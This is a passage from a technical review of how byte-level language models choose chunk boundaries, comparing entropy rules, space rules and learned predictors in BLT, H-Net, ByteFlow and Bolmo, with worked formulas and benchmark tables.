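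These figures show rough parity more than a win. More than half of the monotonic model's lead comes from a single programming test, HumanEval, where it scored 35.4 against 31.1. For these tests the researchers also lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which improved the scores but made the main network run more often, so the models didn't cost the same to run. (BLT has a much clearer advantage on noisy text and spelling, which a later section covers.)

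### The cost of a second model

BLT's entropy model has 100 million parameters and must run on every byte, but BLT's operation count includes only the encoder, main network, decoder and cross-attention. At two operations per parameter, the entropy model would add about 0.2 billion operations per byte. That is a tenth of the operations per byte allowed in the larger equal-compute comparison, but about two thirds of the 0.31 billion allowed in a smaller one with models of around 400 million parameters.

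Entropy boundaries can also work poorly on unfamiliar text. Dolga and colleagues reused BLT's pretrained entropy model on a dataset it had not been trained on, and entropy boundaries gave the worst result of all their methods. They scored 1.20 bits per byte with chunks of at most six bytes, compared with 1.14 for the space rule and 1.16 for a subword model. On Chinese, the average chunk shrank to 1.66 bytes, so the main network ran almost twice for every three-byte character. Their alternative makes each subword token a chunk and marks its end with an extra symbol, and it scored 1.11 on the first dataset. It needs no second network, but its boundaries again come from a tokeniser.

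BLT points out that an entropy model that sees only a few bytes can be replaced by a lookup table, which saves compute. However, in its ablations, entropy models that saw fewer bytes gave worse results. Zheng and colleagues remove the second model by adding a prediction layer to the encoder and calculating entropy from its predictions. Their 2-billion-parameter model with this method averaged 53.2% on eight language-understanding tests, compared with 54.5% for the space rule at nearly the same chunk length. Entropy did better than spaces in BLT's tests, but the 8-billion-parameter comparisons either gave the two rules different chunk lengths or left cross-attention out of the space model. The main argument for entropy on English text is therefore that its chunk length can be adjusted.

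### Text that suits neither rule

The space rule does not suit images, audio or Chinese text, which have no spaces. Every Chinese character begins with a space-like byte followed by two continuation bytes, so SpaceByte cuts after the first byte of each character and produces three-byte chunks that straddle two characters. *SpaceByte* reports that the model did worse than subword models in early experiments on Chinese. Hwang and colleagues found that learned boundaries beat the space rule on Chinese, but that both beat a subword model on code.

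Entropy can also be too low to trigger a boundary where the next byte is hard to compute. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) shows this in worked solutions to school mathematics problems. After "16 − 3 − 4 =", the next byte is almost certainly a digit. Even if the entropy model gives all ten digits equal probability, the entropy is only about 3.32 bits (log₂ 10). When the 1-billion-parameter BLT may start chunks at only 10% of bytes, the threshold is about 3.36 bits, so the model places its boundaries at the starts of ordinary words instead. Only 16% of the computed results got a boundary, and the model predicted 19.0% of the results correctly. Forcing a boundary after each "=" raised accuracy on these results to 51.8% with the same number of chunks.

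Two checks support this explanation. Writing *is* instead of "=" makes a digit less certain, and this raised the share of results that got a boundary from 18.9% to 65.7%. A larger budget also reduces the problem. With boundaries at 20% of bytes, the entropy rule reached 89% of the results. However, BLT needs a tight budget to keep computation low. At 12.5%, which corresponds to chunks of eight bytes, the rule reached 28%.

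The remedy doesn't generalise well. A follow-up, Vera Zúñiga's *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026), trained small models from scratch with a table that decides on a boundary from the previous two bytes. At 50 million parameters, these models got 57.5% of computed results right, compared with 20.7% under the entropy rule, though their bits per byte were slightly worse (1.446 against 1.416). When the solutions were prose without "=" signs, the table's lead over BLT disappeared. Across six kinds of text, no alternative beat entropy on exact words and numbers in more than one. For all these scores, the model was given the correct preceding text. When the small models had to solve whole problems on their own, none got more than 2 in 100 right.

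### Boundaries or compute?

The scratchpad method of Zheng and colleagues addresses patch lag without moving the boundaries. Wherever the encoder's entropy is high inside a chunk, the model pools the chunk's bytes so far, runs the result through the main network, and uses the output for the next bytes. It then discards this temporary vector. The vector joins the processed set, but no other position can read it, so the cache doesn't grow.

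Without scratchpads, average scores on the eight language tests ranged from 48.0% for fixed 16-byte chunks to 55.4% for learned boundaries, with the entropy and space rules in between. With scratchpads, the same four designs scored between 54.2% and 56.2%, and the subword model scored 55.9%. Scratchpads raised training compute by 41% to 74% in the main variants. At equal training compute, they still matched or improved the loss for fixed, space and entropy boundaries, but not for learned ones. Zheng and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a point mean little, but the range of scores narrowed by much more than that, from 7.4 points to 2. A poorly placed boundary seems to lower scores mostly because it leaves a hard-to-predict byte without a recent output from the main network.

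Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, ask whether ordinary subword tokenisers help because they shorten the sequence or because of where they split the text. They gave a plain byte-level Transformer with 1.7 billion parameters one property of subwords at a time. In most tests, the model had that property for the first 50,000 of 100,000 training steps.

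One experiment imitated shorter sequences by summing the embeddings of every four consecutive bytes, so the model read four times as much text for the same computation. Soon after the model returned to ordinary byte training, it overtook the baseline and stayed ahead. Groups of four bytes cut words at arbitrary points, so the gain did not come from good boundaries.

To test boundaries, they added a marker to the embedding of each byte that starts or ends a subword. Both kinds of marker lowered the loss, but end markers lowered it more because they reveal something about the next byte. In this tokeniser, a space can only follow the end of a subword, so a byte without an end marker can't be followed by a space. A real subword model doesn't get this hint because it has to predict where each token ends. In a fairer test, with the markers removed at evaluation, end markers gave no benefit. A model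 trained with start markers still beat the baseline, so it had learned something lasting from knowing where units begin.

Other properties of subwords mattered less. Numbering positions by subword helped only while the numbering was available. Extra embedding parameters helped a little, averaging the loss per subword made almost no difference, and predicting whole subwords made the model worse. Gigant and colleagues tested only English, whose subwords often match meaningful parts of words, and never combined two properties in one model. The benefit of boundaries could therefore be smaller in other languages and could overlap with that of shorter sequences.

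## Learning the boundaries inside the network

Most of the boundaries in the previous section came from outside the main model, from a rule about spaces or a separately trained entropy model, so training on the main model's prediction errors couldn't correct a badly placed boundary. A more ambitious approach is to train the boundary predictor together with everything else, on the same next-byte loss. The main example is Hwang and colleagues' H-Net, whose layout an earlier section described.

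### Why a boundary has no gradient

Gradient descent trains a neural network by computing how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A boundary predictor gives each byte a score and starts a chunk wherever the score passes a threshold, say 0.5. If a score rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the chunks and the loss stay the same, so the derivative is zero. If it rises from 0.499 to 0.501, a new chunk appears, the main network receives an extra vector, and the loss jumps. In both cases, the derivative gives no indication of whether a boundary at that byte would help.

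### Sampling boundaries at random

*Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to get around this. Its model reads characters, and its first two layers process every character. A small MLP then turns each vector into a probability $p_t$ that a chunk ends there, and the model averages the vectors in each chunk. Eight layers process the chunks, and two more process every character again.

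To train the MLP, they draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each character and compute

$$\hat b_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p_t\,u}{(1-p_t)(1-u)}\right)$$

This is the *Gumbel-sigmoid*. Its output $\hat b_t$ exceeds one half exactly when $u > 1 - p_t$, so rounding it produces a boundary with probability $p_t$. The forward pass uses the rounded value, and the backward pass uses $\hat b_t$ itself, which is differentiable in $p_t$. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how close $\hat b_t$ gets to 0 or 1. With $p_t = 0.3$, a draw of $u = 0.8$ gives $\hat b_t = 0.75$, which rounds to a boundary, and a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives 0.16, which does not.

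The prediction loss alone could lead the model to put a boundary after every character, because more chunks mean more computation for each prediction. A second loss term therefore favours boundary counts that would be likely if each character had a fixed chance of ending a chunk. For English that chance was 0.2, or one boundary per five characters on average.

On text8, a standard set of English text in lower-case letters and spaces, the learned boundaries scored 1.136 bits per character, against 1.143 for a standard 12-layer Transformer and 1.166 for fixed groups of four characters. Cutting after every space did slightly better (1.133), as did a predictor that imitated a subword tokeniser (1.134), and both shortened the sequence more than the learned boundaries did. In Hebrew, the learned boundaries did slightly worse than the standard Transformer (1.281 against 1.274), and the loss jumped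 erratically as the researchers varied the preset rate.

Hwang and colleagues argue that the random draws need careful tuning and make the gradients noisy, and that this limited the method to small models with a single level of chunks. Later papers still build on it. *DRIP* (2025) uses the same predictor and random draws to group image patches. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) keeps the overall layout, in which a predictor sits between the byte-level encoder and the main network, and the model copies each chunk vector back to several bytes.

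### H-Net's boundary score and selection

H-Net makes its decisions without random draws. It compares the encoder's vector for each byte, $\hat x_t$, with the vector for the byte before:

$$q_t = W_q\hat x_t, \qquad k_t = W_k\hat x_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \cos(q_t,\,k_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

A cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, and a cosine of −0.8 gives 0.9. The byte is a boundary if $p_t \ge 0.5$, which happens when the two projected vectors are at least 90° apart. The first byte of a text is always a boundary. The formula is based on the assumption that neighbouring vectors differ most where one unit of meaning ends and another begins. Training adjusts the matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$, which determine which differences affect the score.

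The model then keeps the vectors at the boundaries and drops the others. Here is an example with invented scores, in which a dot marks a space:

| Byte | t | h | e | · | c | a | t | · | s | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $p_t$ | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Boundary | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Chunk output it receives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
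| Byte it must predict | h | e | · | c | a | t | · | s | a | t | next |

The main network receives three vectors, those of bytes 1, 4 and 8, and returns three outputs, $\hat z_1$, $\hat z_2$ and $\hat z_3$.

### Smoothing and the straight-through estimator

If H-Net simply copied these outputs back to the bytes, the scores would still get no gradient from the prediction loss. So it first blends each output with the earlier ones, using the score $P_m$ of the $m$-th boundary as the weight:

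$$\bar z_m = P_m\,\hat z_m + (1-P_m)\,\bar z_{m-1}$$

In the example, $\bar z_2$ is 0.9 of the second output and 0.1 of the first, and $\bar z_3$ is 0.6 of the third, 0.36 of the second and 0.04 of the first. When confidence in a boundary is high, its output is almost unchanged. As confidence falls, up to half of the result comes from earlier outputs, which limits the damage if the boundary is in the wrong place.

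This blend is smooth in $P_m$, and its derivative is $\hat z_m - \bar z_{m-1}$, the difference between the new output and the old one. Suppose the bytes after the second space in the example are easier to predict from the new output than from the old. Then a larger $P_3$ lowers the loss, so training raises $P_3$. If the old output predicts those bytes equally well, nothing pushes $P_3$ up, and the ratio loss described below can push it down.

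Bytes that aren't boundaries need another route. H-Net computes a *confidence* for every byte, $c_t = p_t$ at a boundary and $c_t = 1 - p_t$ elsewhere, and multiplies the chunk output that the byte receives by

$$\mathrm{STE}(c_t) = c_t + \mathrm{stopgradient}(1 - c_t)$$

The stop-gradient makes training treat its argument as a constant. The expression equals $c_t + 1 - c_t = 1$, so the multiplication changes nothing in the forward pass. Its derivative with respect to $c_t$ is also 1, as though the network had scaled the output by its confidence. This is the *straight-through estimator*, an older technique for training through a rounding step. In the example, the confidence at the letter *c* is 0.7. If a stronger contribution from the main network would help there, training raises the confidence and pushes $p_t$ further below 0.5. If it would hurt, the confidence falls, $p_t$ rises towards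 0.5, and eventually a boundary appears.

The formulas show that the two routes carry different information. At an existing boundary, the gradient compares two outputs that the main network computed, so it gives direct evidence about the effect of weakening that boundary. The main network never ran at the other bytes, so the gradient there can't measure what a boundary would have contributed and gives only indirect evidence about adding one.

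Finally, the model adds a learned projection of the encoder's vector at each byte, so the decoder has the details of that byte as well as the main network's output for the chunk.

### Steering the compression ratio

H-Net has the same problem as the earlier model, since nothing in the prediction loss rewards saving computation. Hwang and colleagues add a *ratio loss* with a target of one boundary per $N$ bytes. Write $F$ for the fraction of bytes that are boundaries and $G$ for the average score:

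$$\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Bigl((N-1)\,FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Bigr)$$

For $N = 6$, the loss is 1.0 when $F$ and $G$ are both 1/6. It is 1.8 when both are 1/2, and 1.2 when both are 0. Putting a boundary at every byte with full confidence gives a loss of 6.0. In the example above, $F = 3/11$ and $G = 0.33$, so the loss is 1.12.

Rearranging the formula makes its behaviour easier to see:

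$$\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}} = 1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\Bigl(F - \tfrac1N\Bigr)\Bigl(G - \tfrac1N\Bigr)$$

$F$ comes from a count and has no gradient, so training acts only through $G$. The slope in $G$ is positive when there are too many boundaries and negative when there are too few, so the loss lowers the scores in the first case and raises them in the second. The loss can fall below 1.0, however. If every byte after the first scored 0.4, there would be almost no boundaries, and the loss would be about 0.72. Hwang and colleagues saw values below 1 during training. This does little harm, because with $F$ near 0 the loss keeps raising the scores until some of them pass 0.5. Scores close to 0 or 1 also bring $F$ and $G$ together.

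The target constrains the model only weakly. The ratio loss has a weight of 0.03 in the total loss, and the H-Net with a target of six bytes per chunk settled at 4.8. If $F$ and $G$ were both 1/4.8, the penalty for missing the target would be about 0.0004, so even a tiny improvement in prediction would outweigh it. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang and Nakagawa (2026) move the target gradually from low to high compression during training. They report steadier training and better final scores than with a fixed target.

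### What a kept vector stands for

Diagrams of chunking usually draw boxes around runs of bytes, and a reader naturally assumes that each box becomes one vector. In H-Net that is misleading. A picture of the example would show "·cat" as the second chunk. But the vector that the main network receives for it is the encoder's state at the space, and by then the encoder has read only "the·". It contains nothing about *c*, *a* or *t*. The main network's output for this vector then helps to predict *c*, *a*, *t* and the following space. Information about *cat* first reaches the main network in the third vector, at the second space. Each kept vector therefore summarises the bytes up to its own and serves the predictions that follow, up to and including the next boundary byte. (Neitemeier and colleagues warn readers of their own pictures about the same offset.)

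The dynamic pooling model of Nawrot and colleagues has the same timing. The output for a chunk becomes available at the chunk's last character and is used for the predictions after it. Nawrot and colleagues place the boundary character at the end of a chunk, while Hwang and colleagues place it at the start, but the main network's output reaches the same characters either way.

Because H-Net copies only the boundary byte's vector, the encoder must already have stored everything useful about the preceding bytes in it. Hwang and colleagues tried replacing this selection with averages, maxima or cross-attention over each chunk, and none of these did better than keeping the boundary vector. Nawrot and colleagues got a different result in their model. With space boundaries, averaging reached 1.133 bits per character, better than the 1.144 from keeping only the last vector. The type of encoder may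 explain the difference. Nawrot and colleagues' encoder had two Transformer layers, whereas H-Net's has four *Mamba-2* layers. A Mamba-2 layer has no queries or keys. It reads from left to right and carries a summary of fixed size, so it already has to compress the past at every step.

### Results at equal compute

Hwang and colleagues trained all their models on the same English web text at two sizes, matching the computation per byte within each size. The smaller size uses as much computation as a subword Transformer with 760 million parameters, and the larger uses as much as one with 1.3 billion. The *space rule* in this table is an H-Net that cuts at spaces and similar characters but otherwise has the same design. The model with two learned stages puts one H-Net inside another. The first stage groups bytes into chunks, and the second groups those chunks into larger ones, with a target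 of three inputs per chunk at each stage.

| Model | Bytes per vector in the main network | Bits per byte, smaller size | Bits per byte, larger size | Average on seven tests, larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | 4.6 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 55.5% |
| Space rule | 6.0 | 0.755 | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| One learned stage | 4.7 to 4.8 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| Two learned stages | 6.9 to 7.0 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 58.2% |

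Learning one set of boundaries did not lower the loss compared with cutting at spaces. The two tie at the smaller size, although Hwang and colleagues describe the learned version as stronger, and the space rule is ahead by 0.002 at the larger size. This is probably because the one-stage model mostly learned to cut at spaces, as a later section describes. At the larger size, the learned version has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 billion for the space rule. Its chunks are shorter, so its main network runs more often and must be smaller to stay within the same compute budget.

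On English, the gain comes from the second stage. At the larger size, the two-stage model's loss was 2% lower than the subword model's. At the smaller size, the two-stage model averaged 55.5% on the seven tests, the same as the larger subword model, but its bits per byte were worse (0.743 against 0.730).

Whether *learning* the second stage matters is less clear. Compared with the one-stage model, the two-stage model also has an extra level of processing, longer chunks and, at the larger size, 300 million more parameters. Hwang and colleagues didn't train a model that cuts at spaces and then groups the words by a second rule, as the model of Videau and colleagues does with pairs of words. Comparing the two-stage model with one like that would show how much of the 2% a fixed rule could have captured.

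At the larger size, the byte models also needed a lot of data to overtake the subword Transformer. The two-stage model did so after 30 billion bytes of training, the one-stage model after 100 billion and the space-rule model after 200 billion. A shorter experiment could therefore rank the designs differently.

### Chinese, code and DNA

Learned boundaries have a clearer advantage on text without spaces. On Chinese and program code, Hwang and colleagues compared the two-stage model with the space rule and with a subword Transformer that used the Llama 3 tokeniser. They adjusted the number of layers in each main network to account for the different chunk lengths.

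| Model | Chinese: bits per byte | Chinese: bytes per vector | Code: bits per byte | Code: bytes per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | 0.740 | 3.6 | 0.338 | 3.6 |
| Space rule | 0.748 | 3.4 | 0.316 | 8.0 |
| Two learned stages | 0.703 | 5.8 | 0.316 | 7.2 |

On Chinese, the learned model's loss is 6% lower than the space rule's, and its chunks hold nearly two characters on average instead of about one. On a Chinese test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the learned model scored 66.3%, the space rule 62.9% and the subword model 59.9%. On code, it ties with the space rule, and both beat the subword model by about 6%. Code is full of spaces, line breaks and brackets, which already mark its units well. The experiment had no one-stage model, so it doesn't show whether the gain on Chinese comes from the learned boundaries or from the second stage. The boundaries are a plausible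 cause, since the space rule cuts Chinese characters after their first byte.

Hwang and colleagues also trained small models on the human genome, using the four letters of DNA as input units. In the middle phase of training, before the learning rate started to fall, a one-stage H-Net with a target of three letters per chunk needed 3.6 times less data than a model without chunks to reach the same loss. At the end of training, perplexity was 2.705 for the H-Net with a Transformer as its main network and 2.769 for the plain Transformer, a difference of about 2% in bits per letter. The H-Net also had more than twice as many parameters (64 million against 29 million). DNA has no spaces or other obvious marks to cut at, and the experiment had no rule-based boundaries for comparison, so it shows that chunking helps on DNA but not how good the learned boundaries are.

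### Which parts matter

Hwang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the two-stage model one at a time, in shorter runs at the smaller size. Without the smoothing step, the compression ratio fluctuated severely throughout training, the model never settled on consistent boundaries, and its loss was much worse. This fits the earlier point that only smoothing gives a gradient that compares two real outputs. Two other changes did less harm, though each made the ratio less steady and the final loss somewhat worse. One replaced the cosine with a score computed from each byte's vector alone. The other dropped the straight-through estimator, so that the confidence actually scaled the output.

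Other parts of the design turned out to matter more than the choice of boundaries. With the same space rule throughout, the original SpaceByte design scored 0.791 bits per byte at the smaller size. Replacing its Transformer encoder and decoder with Mamba-2 layers and adjusting the layer sizes brought this to 0.760. A normalisation step after each sub-network, a learned projection on the path from encoder to decoder, and higher learning rates for the outer layers then brought it to 0.755. Learned boundaries left the figure at 0.755. (The 0.791 may be a little unfair to SpaceByte, because the reimplementation omitted the original's adjustment of learning rates.)

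In H-Net too, an encoder and decoder made only of Transformer layers gave by far the worst results, even though they used more compute. Mamba-2 layers also helped when the input was already subword tokens. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that Mamba-2 layers are good at compressing a sequence into fewer vectors, whatever the size of the input units.

Another possible explanation for H-Net's results is that it has more parameters for the same compute. The H-Net paper tested this by giving a plain byte-level Transformer a similar number of parameters through a *mixture of experts*, in which each byte passes through only some of the network's MLPs. The Transformer improved but still performed far worse than both H-Nets.

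H-Nets trained from scratch have been tested only at moderate sizes. The largest matched the compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer, and Hwang and colleagues didn't try three stages. (The next section covers an H-Net built around the frozen layers of a larger Llama model.) They estimate that training may take up to twice as long as for a standard model. Memory use depends on the number of chunks, which varies with the text, so a batch with unusually many chunks can exceed the hardware's memory.

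### Choosing bytes by how much they add

Deng, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *ByteFlow*, avoid both the missing gradient and the varying memory. Their model always keeps a fixed number of vectors, 3,200 out of 8,192 by default, or one for every 2.56 bytes. It ranks the bytes by a formula from information theory, the *coding rate*, which estimates how many bits it would take to store a set of vectors to a given precision:

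$$R(h_{1:t}) = \frac12\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,h_{1:t}\,h_{1:t}^\top\right), \qquad \Delta R_t = R(h_{1:t}) - R(h_{1:t-1})$$

Here $h_{1:t}$ contains the encoder's vectors for the first $t$ bytes, $d$ is their width, and $\varepsilon$ sets the precision. Each byte's score $\Delta R_t$ is the amount by which its vector raises the total. The model keeps the first position and those with the highest scores.

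For vectors of length 1 with $d/\varepsilon^2 = 10$, the first vector has a coding rate of $\tfrac12\ln 11 = 1.20$. A second, identical vector adds only 0.32 because it points in a direction already covered, whereas a second vector at right angles to the first adds another 1.20. H-Net's cosine compares a byte only with its neighbour, while the coding rate compares it with everything before it. In the sequence A, B, A, with A and B at right angles, the cosine shows a large change at the third position, but the coding rate rises by only 0.32 there because A has occurred before.

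The formula has no trainable weights of its own. Boundaries move during training only because the encoder's vectors change, so the model doesn't need smoothing or a straight-through estimator. The drawback is that the prediction loss no longer acts directly on the boundary decisions.

Deng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing boundaries in the same architecture, with about 600 million parameters and 50 billion bytes of training text.

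| How the model chooses boundaries | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Coding rate | 0.86 |
| Learned predictor with random draws | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the next byte | 0.91 |
| Cosine between neighbours | 0.92 |
| Word boundaries | 0.94 |
| Fixed length | 0.96 |
| Random | 1.04 |
| *Subword Transformer, for comparison* | 0.89 |

The cosine row ranks bytes by the raw similarity of neighbouring vectors, without H-Net's learned matrices, smoothing or ratio loss, so it doesn't test H-Net. Word boundaries may have done poorly because the training run was short, since the space rule of Hwang and colleagues overtook their larger subword model only after 200 billion bytes. The learned predictor with random draws, which is the method of Nawrot and colleagues, did slightly better than entropy and cosine here. That counts against the view that its instability limits it to small models.

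Deng and colleagues attribute the coding rate's lead to its ability to preserve the structure of the encoder's vectors, but a result from their own shortcut makes this somewhat doubtful. To save time, they approximate the coding rate by the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, so a byte's score is just the squared length of its own vector, regardless of its direction or what came before. This version scored 0.87, almost as good as the full formula, so most of the advantage seems to come from picking long vectors and little from picking new directions.

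The paper's accuracy scores deserve less weight than its losses. Between the 600-million and the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the subword Transformer and three byte-level baselines all gain exactly 11.00 points on each of six tests, and a fourth baseline gains 10.00 on every test. Separate measurements wouldn't produce such regular gaps. This is also a reason to treat the losses as provisional until another group reproduces them.

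Fixing the number of chunks also causes a problem during generation. In training, the model ranks all 8,192 bytes of a text together, so whether byte 100 becomes a boundary depends on later bytes, which don't exist yet when the model generates text. Mixture-of-Depths has the same problem because it selects tokens by percentile.

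## Choosing a boundary before the next byte is known

An ordinary subword tokeniser runs on finished text, so it can use later characters to decide where a token ends. A model generating text doesn't have those characters yet. Suppose the tokeniser's vocabulary contains both "·token" and "·tokens", with a dot marking the space. A token ends after the *n* in *the token is* but not in *the tokens are*, although both texts are identical up to that letter. A subword model avoids this choice when it writes, because picking "·token" settles the letters and the boundary together. A byte model that groups bytes into chunks has only the text up to the *n* and must either end the chunk there or wait.

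Subword models have a related problem with prompts. If a prompt ends with *the token*, the tokeniser produces "·token". In the training data, an *s* almost never followed "·token", because the tokeniser encodes the plural as "·tokens", so the model is very unlikely to write the plural. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2025) points out that even a space at the end of a prompt can matter, and gives exact and approximate algorithms for converting a token model's probabilities into character probabilities.

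### Waiting for one more byte

H-Net marks the first byte of each chunk rather than the last, so it can score each byte after generating it. After *token*, a space can start a new chunk, while an *s* can continue the current one. A byte's score doesn't depend on later bytes, so the model places the same boundaries while generating text as it would when reading the finished text.

Suppose the model continues the prompt *the token* with "s·ar", on its way to writing *tokens are*. The scores in this example are invented. The main network produced its latest output, A, at the space before *token*, and the decoder has just used A to predict *s*.

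| Step | Byte the model reads | Score | Main network | Output the decoder uses | Next byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0.1 | idle | A | · |
| 2 | · | 0.9 | runs, giving B | 0.9 B + 0.1 A | a |
| 3 | a | 0.2 | idle | same as step 2 | r |
| 4 | r | 0.1 | idle | same as step 2 | e |

The encoder and decoder run four times, while the main network runs once and adds one entry to its key-value cache. Between steps, the model also has to store the latest smoothed output and the key of the latest byte, which it needs to compute the next score.

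The drawback of waiting is that the model has to predict the first byte of each chunk from the previous chunk's output. This matters little when that byte is a space. But if a boundary falls inside *flowerbed*, the model must predict the *b*, which is hard to guess, from an output that it computed before the *f*. This is the patch lag that Zheng and colleagues describe.

### Imitating a tokeniser without its view of the text

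One byte of delay isn't always enough to reproduce a tokeniser's boundaries. Hwang and colleagues built a one-stage H-Net around the frozen layers of Meta's subword model Llama 3.2 3B, with new encoder and decoder layers replacing the tokeniser and the vocabulary tables. During training on 189 billion bytes, one extra loss encouraged the model to place a boundary at the first byte of every Llama token. Another pulled the vector at that byte towards the embedding of the token that had just ended, so that the frozen layers would receive inputs similar to those they were trained on.

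No predictor that reads only the past can satisfy the boundary loss completely. Llama's tokeniser splits *distill* into "·dist" and "ill" but keeps *distinct* whole. At the *i*, the model should start a chunk in the first word but not in the second, and only the next letter tells them apart. *Applicable* becomes "·app" and "licable", while *applicant* stays whole, so the right decision at the *l* depends on a letter four bytes later. (The paper says two, but the spellings agree for three letters after the *l*.)

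The H-Net still matched the tokeniser at more than 99.5% of bytes, whereas cutting at spaces would match fewer than 95%. An error rate of 0.5% is one wrong decision in about 200 bytes, or roughly 40 tokens. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 64.7% for Llama to 61.7%, and on the MMLU knowledge test from 56.1% to 51.9%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the loss to boundaries that can't be predicted in time. They didn't test a version with the tokeniser's true boundaries, so the size of that effect is unknown.

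### Reading ahead in the prompt, announcing boundaries in the output

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, into a byte model of the same name whose boundary predictor reads one byte ahead. The predictor uses H-Net's cosine score shifted by one position, so it compares each byte with the next and decides whether a chunk *ends* between them.

H-Net also reads the byte after *token* before deciding whether to place a boundary there, so it has the same information about that gap as Bolmo. Bolmo passes the vector at the *n* to the main network. This vector covers exactly *token*, as the parent model's embedding did, and the main network has already run when the decoder predicts the byte after *n*. H-Net instead passes on the vector one byte later.

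The predictor can work this way on a prompt or a training text, where the next byte is already there. During generation the next byte doesn't exist yet, so Bolmo's decoder marks the boundary itself. Its output vocabulary has 512 entries instead of 256, because each byte appears once in plain form and once with an end-of-chunk mark. When the model outputs *n* with the mark, the chunk closes and the main network runs. A plain *n* keeps the chunk open, so an *s* can still be added to it.

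The mark also makes it possible to copy the parent model exactly. Writing "n|" for a marked *n*, the byte probabilities should satisfy

$$P(\text{·})\,P(\text{t})\,P(\text{o})\,P(\text{k})\,P(\text{e})\,P(\text{n|}) = P_{\text{parent}}(\text{·token})$$

where each factor is conditional on the text before it. Suppose the parent gives "·token" a probability of 0.03 and "·tokens" 0.02, and no other token starts with "·toke". At the last letter, the decoder should then give 0.6 to the marked *n* and 0.4 to the plain one. Without the mark, the product would be 0.05, the probability of both words together, and the training procedure couldn't compare the two models token by token.

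A boundary after *n* indicates that the next byte probably isn't *s*. Bolmo's training accounts for this information because the decoder has to predict the boundary mark, which adds to the loss. If the network instead learns a boundary score from the prediction loss, as H-Net does, the loss doesn't account for the information in the score. The smoothing step mixes the score itself into the outputs, and a 16-bit number has more than enough room to encode the next byte. The decoder could then read the next byte from the score during training and fail when generating. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore trained the predictor only to imitate the parent's token boundaries, which it did with over 99% accuracy.

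An ablation compared this predictor with two that read only the past. A predictor of token ends made many more boundary errors. A predictor of token starts, as in H-Net's distillation, found the boundaries easily but gave the main network vectors that matched the parent's embeddings poorly. Only the predictor that read ahead did well on both, and it had the best test scores.

In the first stage of the full conversion, the new parts trained on 43 billion bytes while the parent's layers stayed frozen. In the second, the whole model trained on 173 billion more. The table shows average scores by type of test, with a Byte Latent Transformer for comparison.

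| Tests | Olmo 3 7B (parent) | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 |
| Other language and question answering | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.4 |

The large lead over BLT is weak evidence about boundaries, since BLT trained from scratch on other data while Bolmo started from a strong pretrained model. Bolmo's spelling score also benefits from training on 75 million tokens of spelling exercises. It leads in programming because it solves more problems within 16 attempts, but on the first attempt it usually did slightly worse than Olmo. Minixhofer and colleagues found that further training also hurt Olmo, and they attribute most of the remaining gap to that.

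At 4.4 bytes per chunk, the compression ratio of its parent model Olmo, Bolmo generated about 125 bytes per second, while Olmo generated about 150. Bolmo was faster than Olmo only with chunks of about 6.6 bytes, which it can learn if training removes some of Olmo's token boundaries.

### What the next byte reveals

*The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) shows that how much a byte of lookahead helps depends on how the text is encoded. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses three bytes for each character in many Asian scripts, and the first byte holds only 4 of the 16 bits that identify the character. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the vowel sign *i* attaches to the letter before it, while the letter *ma* begins a new written character. Both start with the same UTF-8 byte, so a predictor that reads one byte ahead must treat them alike when the preceding text is the same, however well it is trained.

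UBE, an alternative encoding, writes these characters in two bytes, as UTF-16 does, but puts the byte that distinguishes neighbouring letters first. Kim trained small recurrent networks with Bolmo's boundary rule to find the boundaries between written characters in 17 languages. A control used the same two bytes in reverse order. The error in the table is the average of the rates of missed boundaries and false cuts.

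| Bytes of lookahead | UTF-8 | UBE | UBE, bytes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.76% | 0.06% | 8.62% |
| 2 | 6.37% | 0.16% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.20% |

The control has the same sequence length as UBE but does about as badly as UTF-8 with one byte of lookahead. The improvement therefore comes from the information in the next byte, and the shorter sequence contributes almost nothing.

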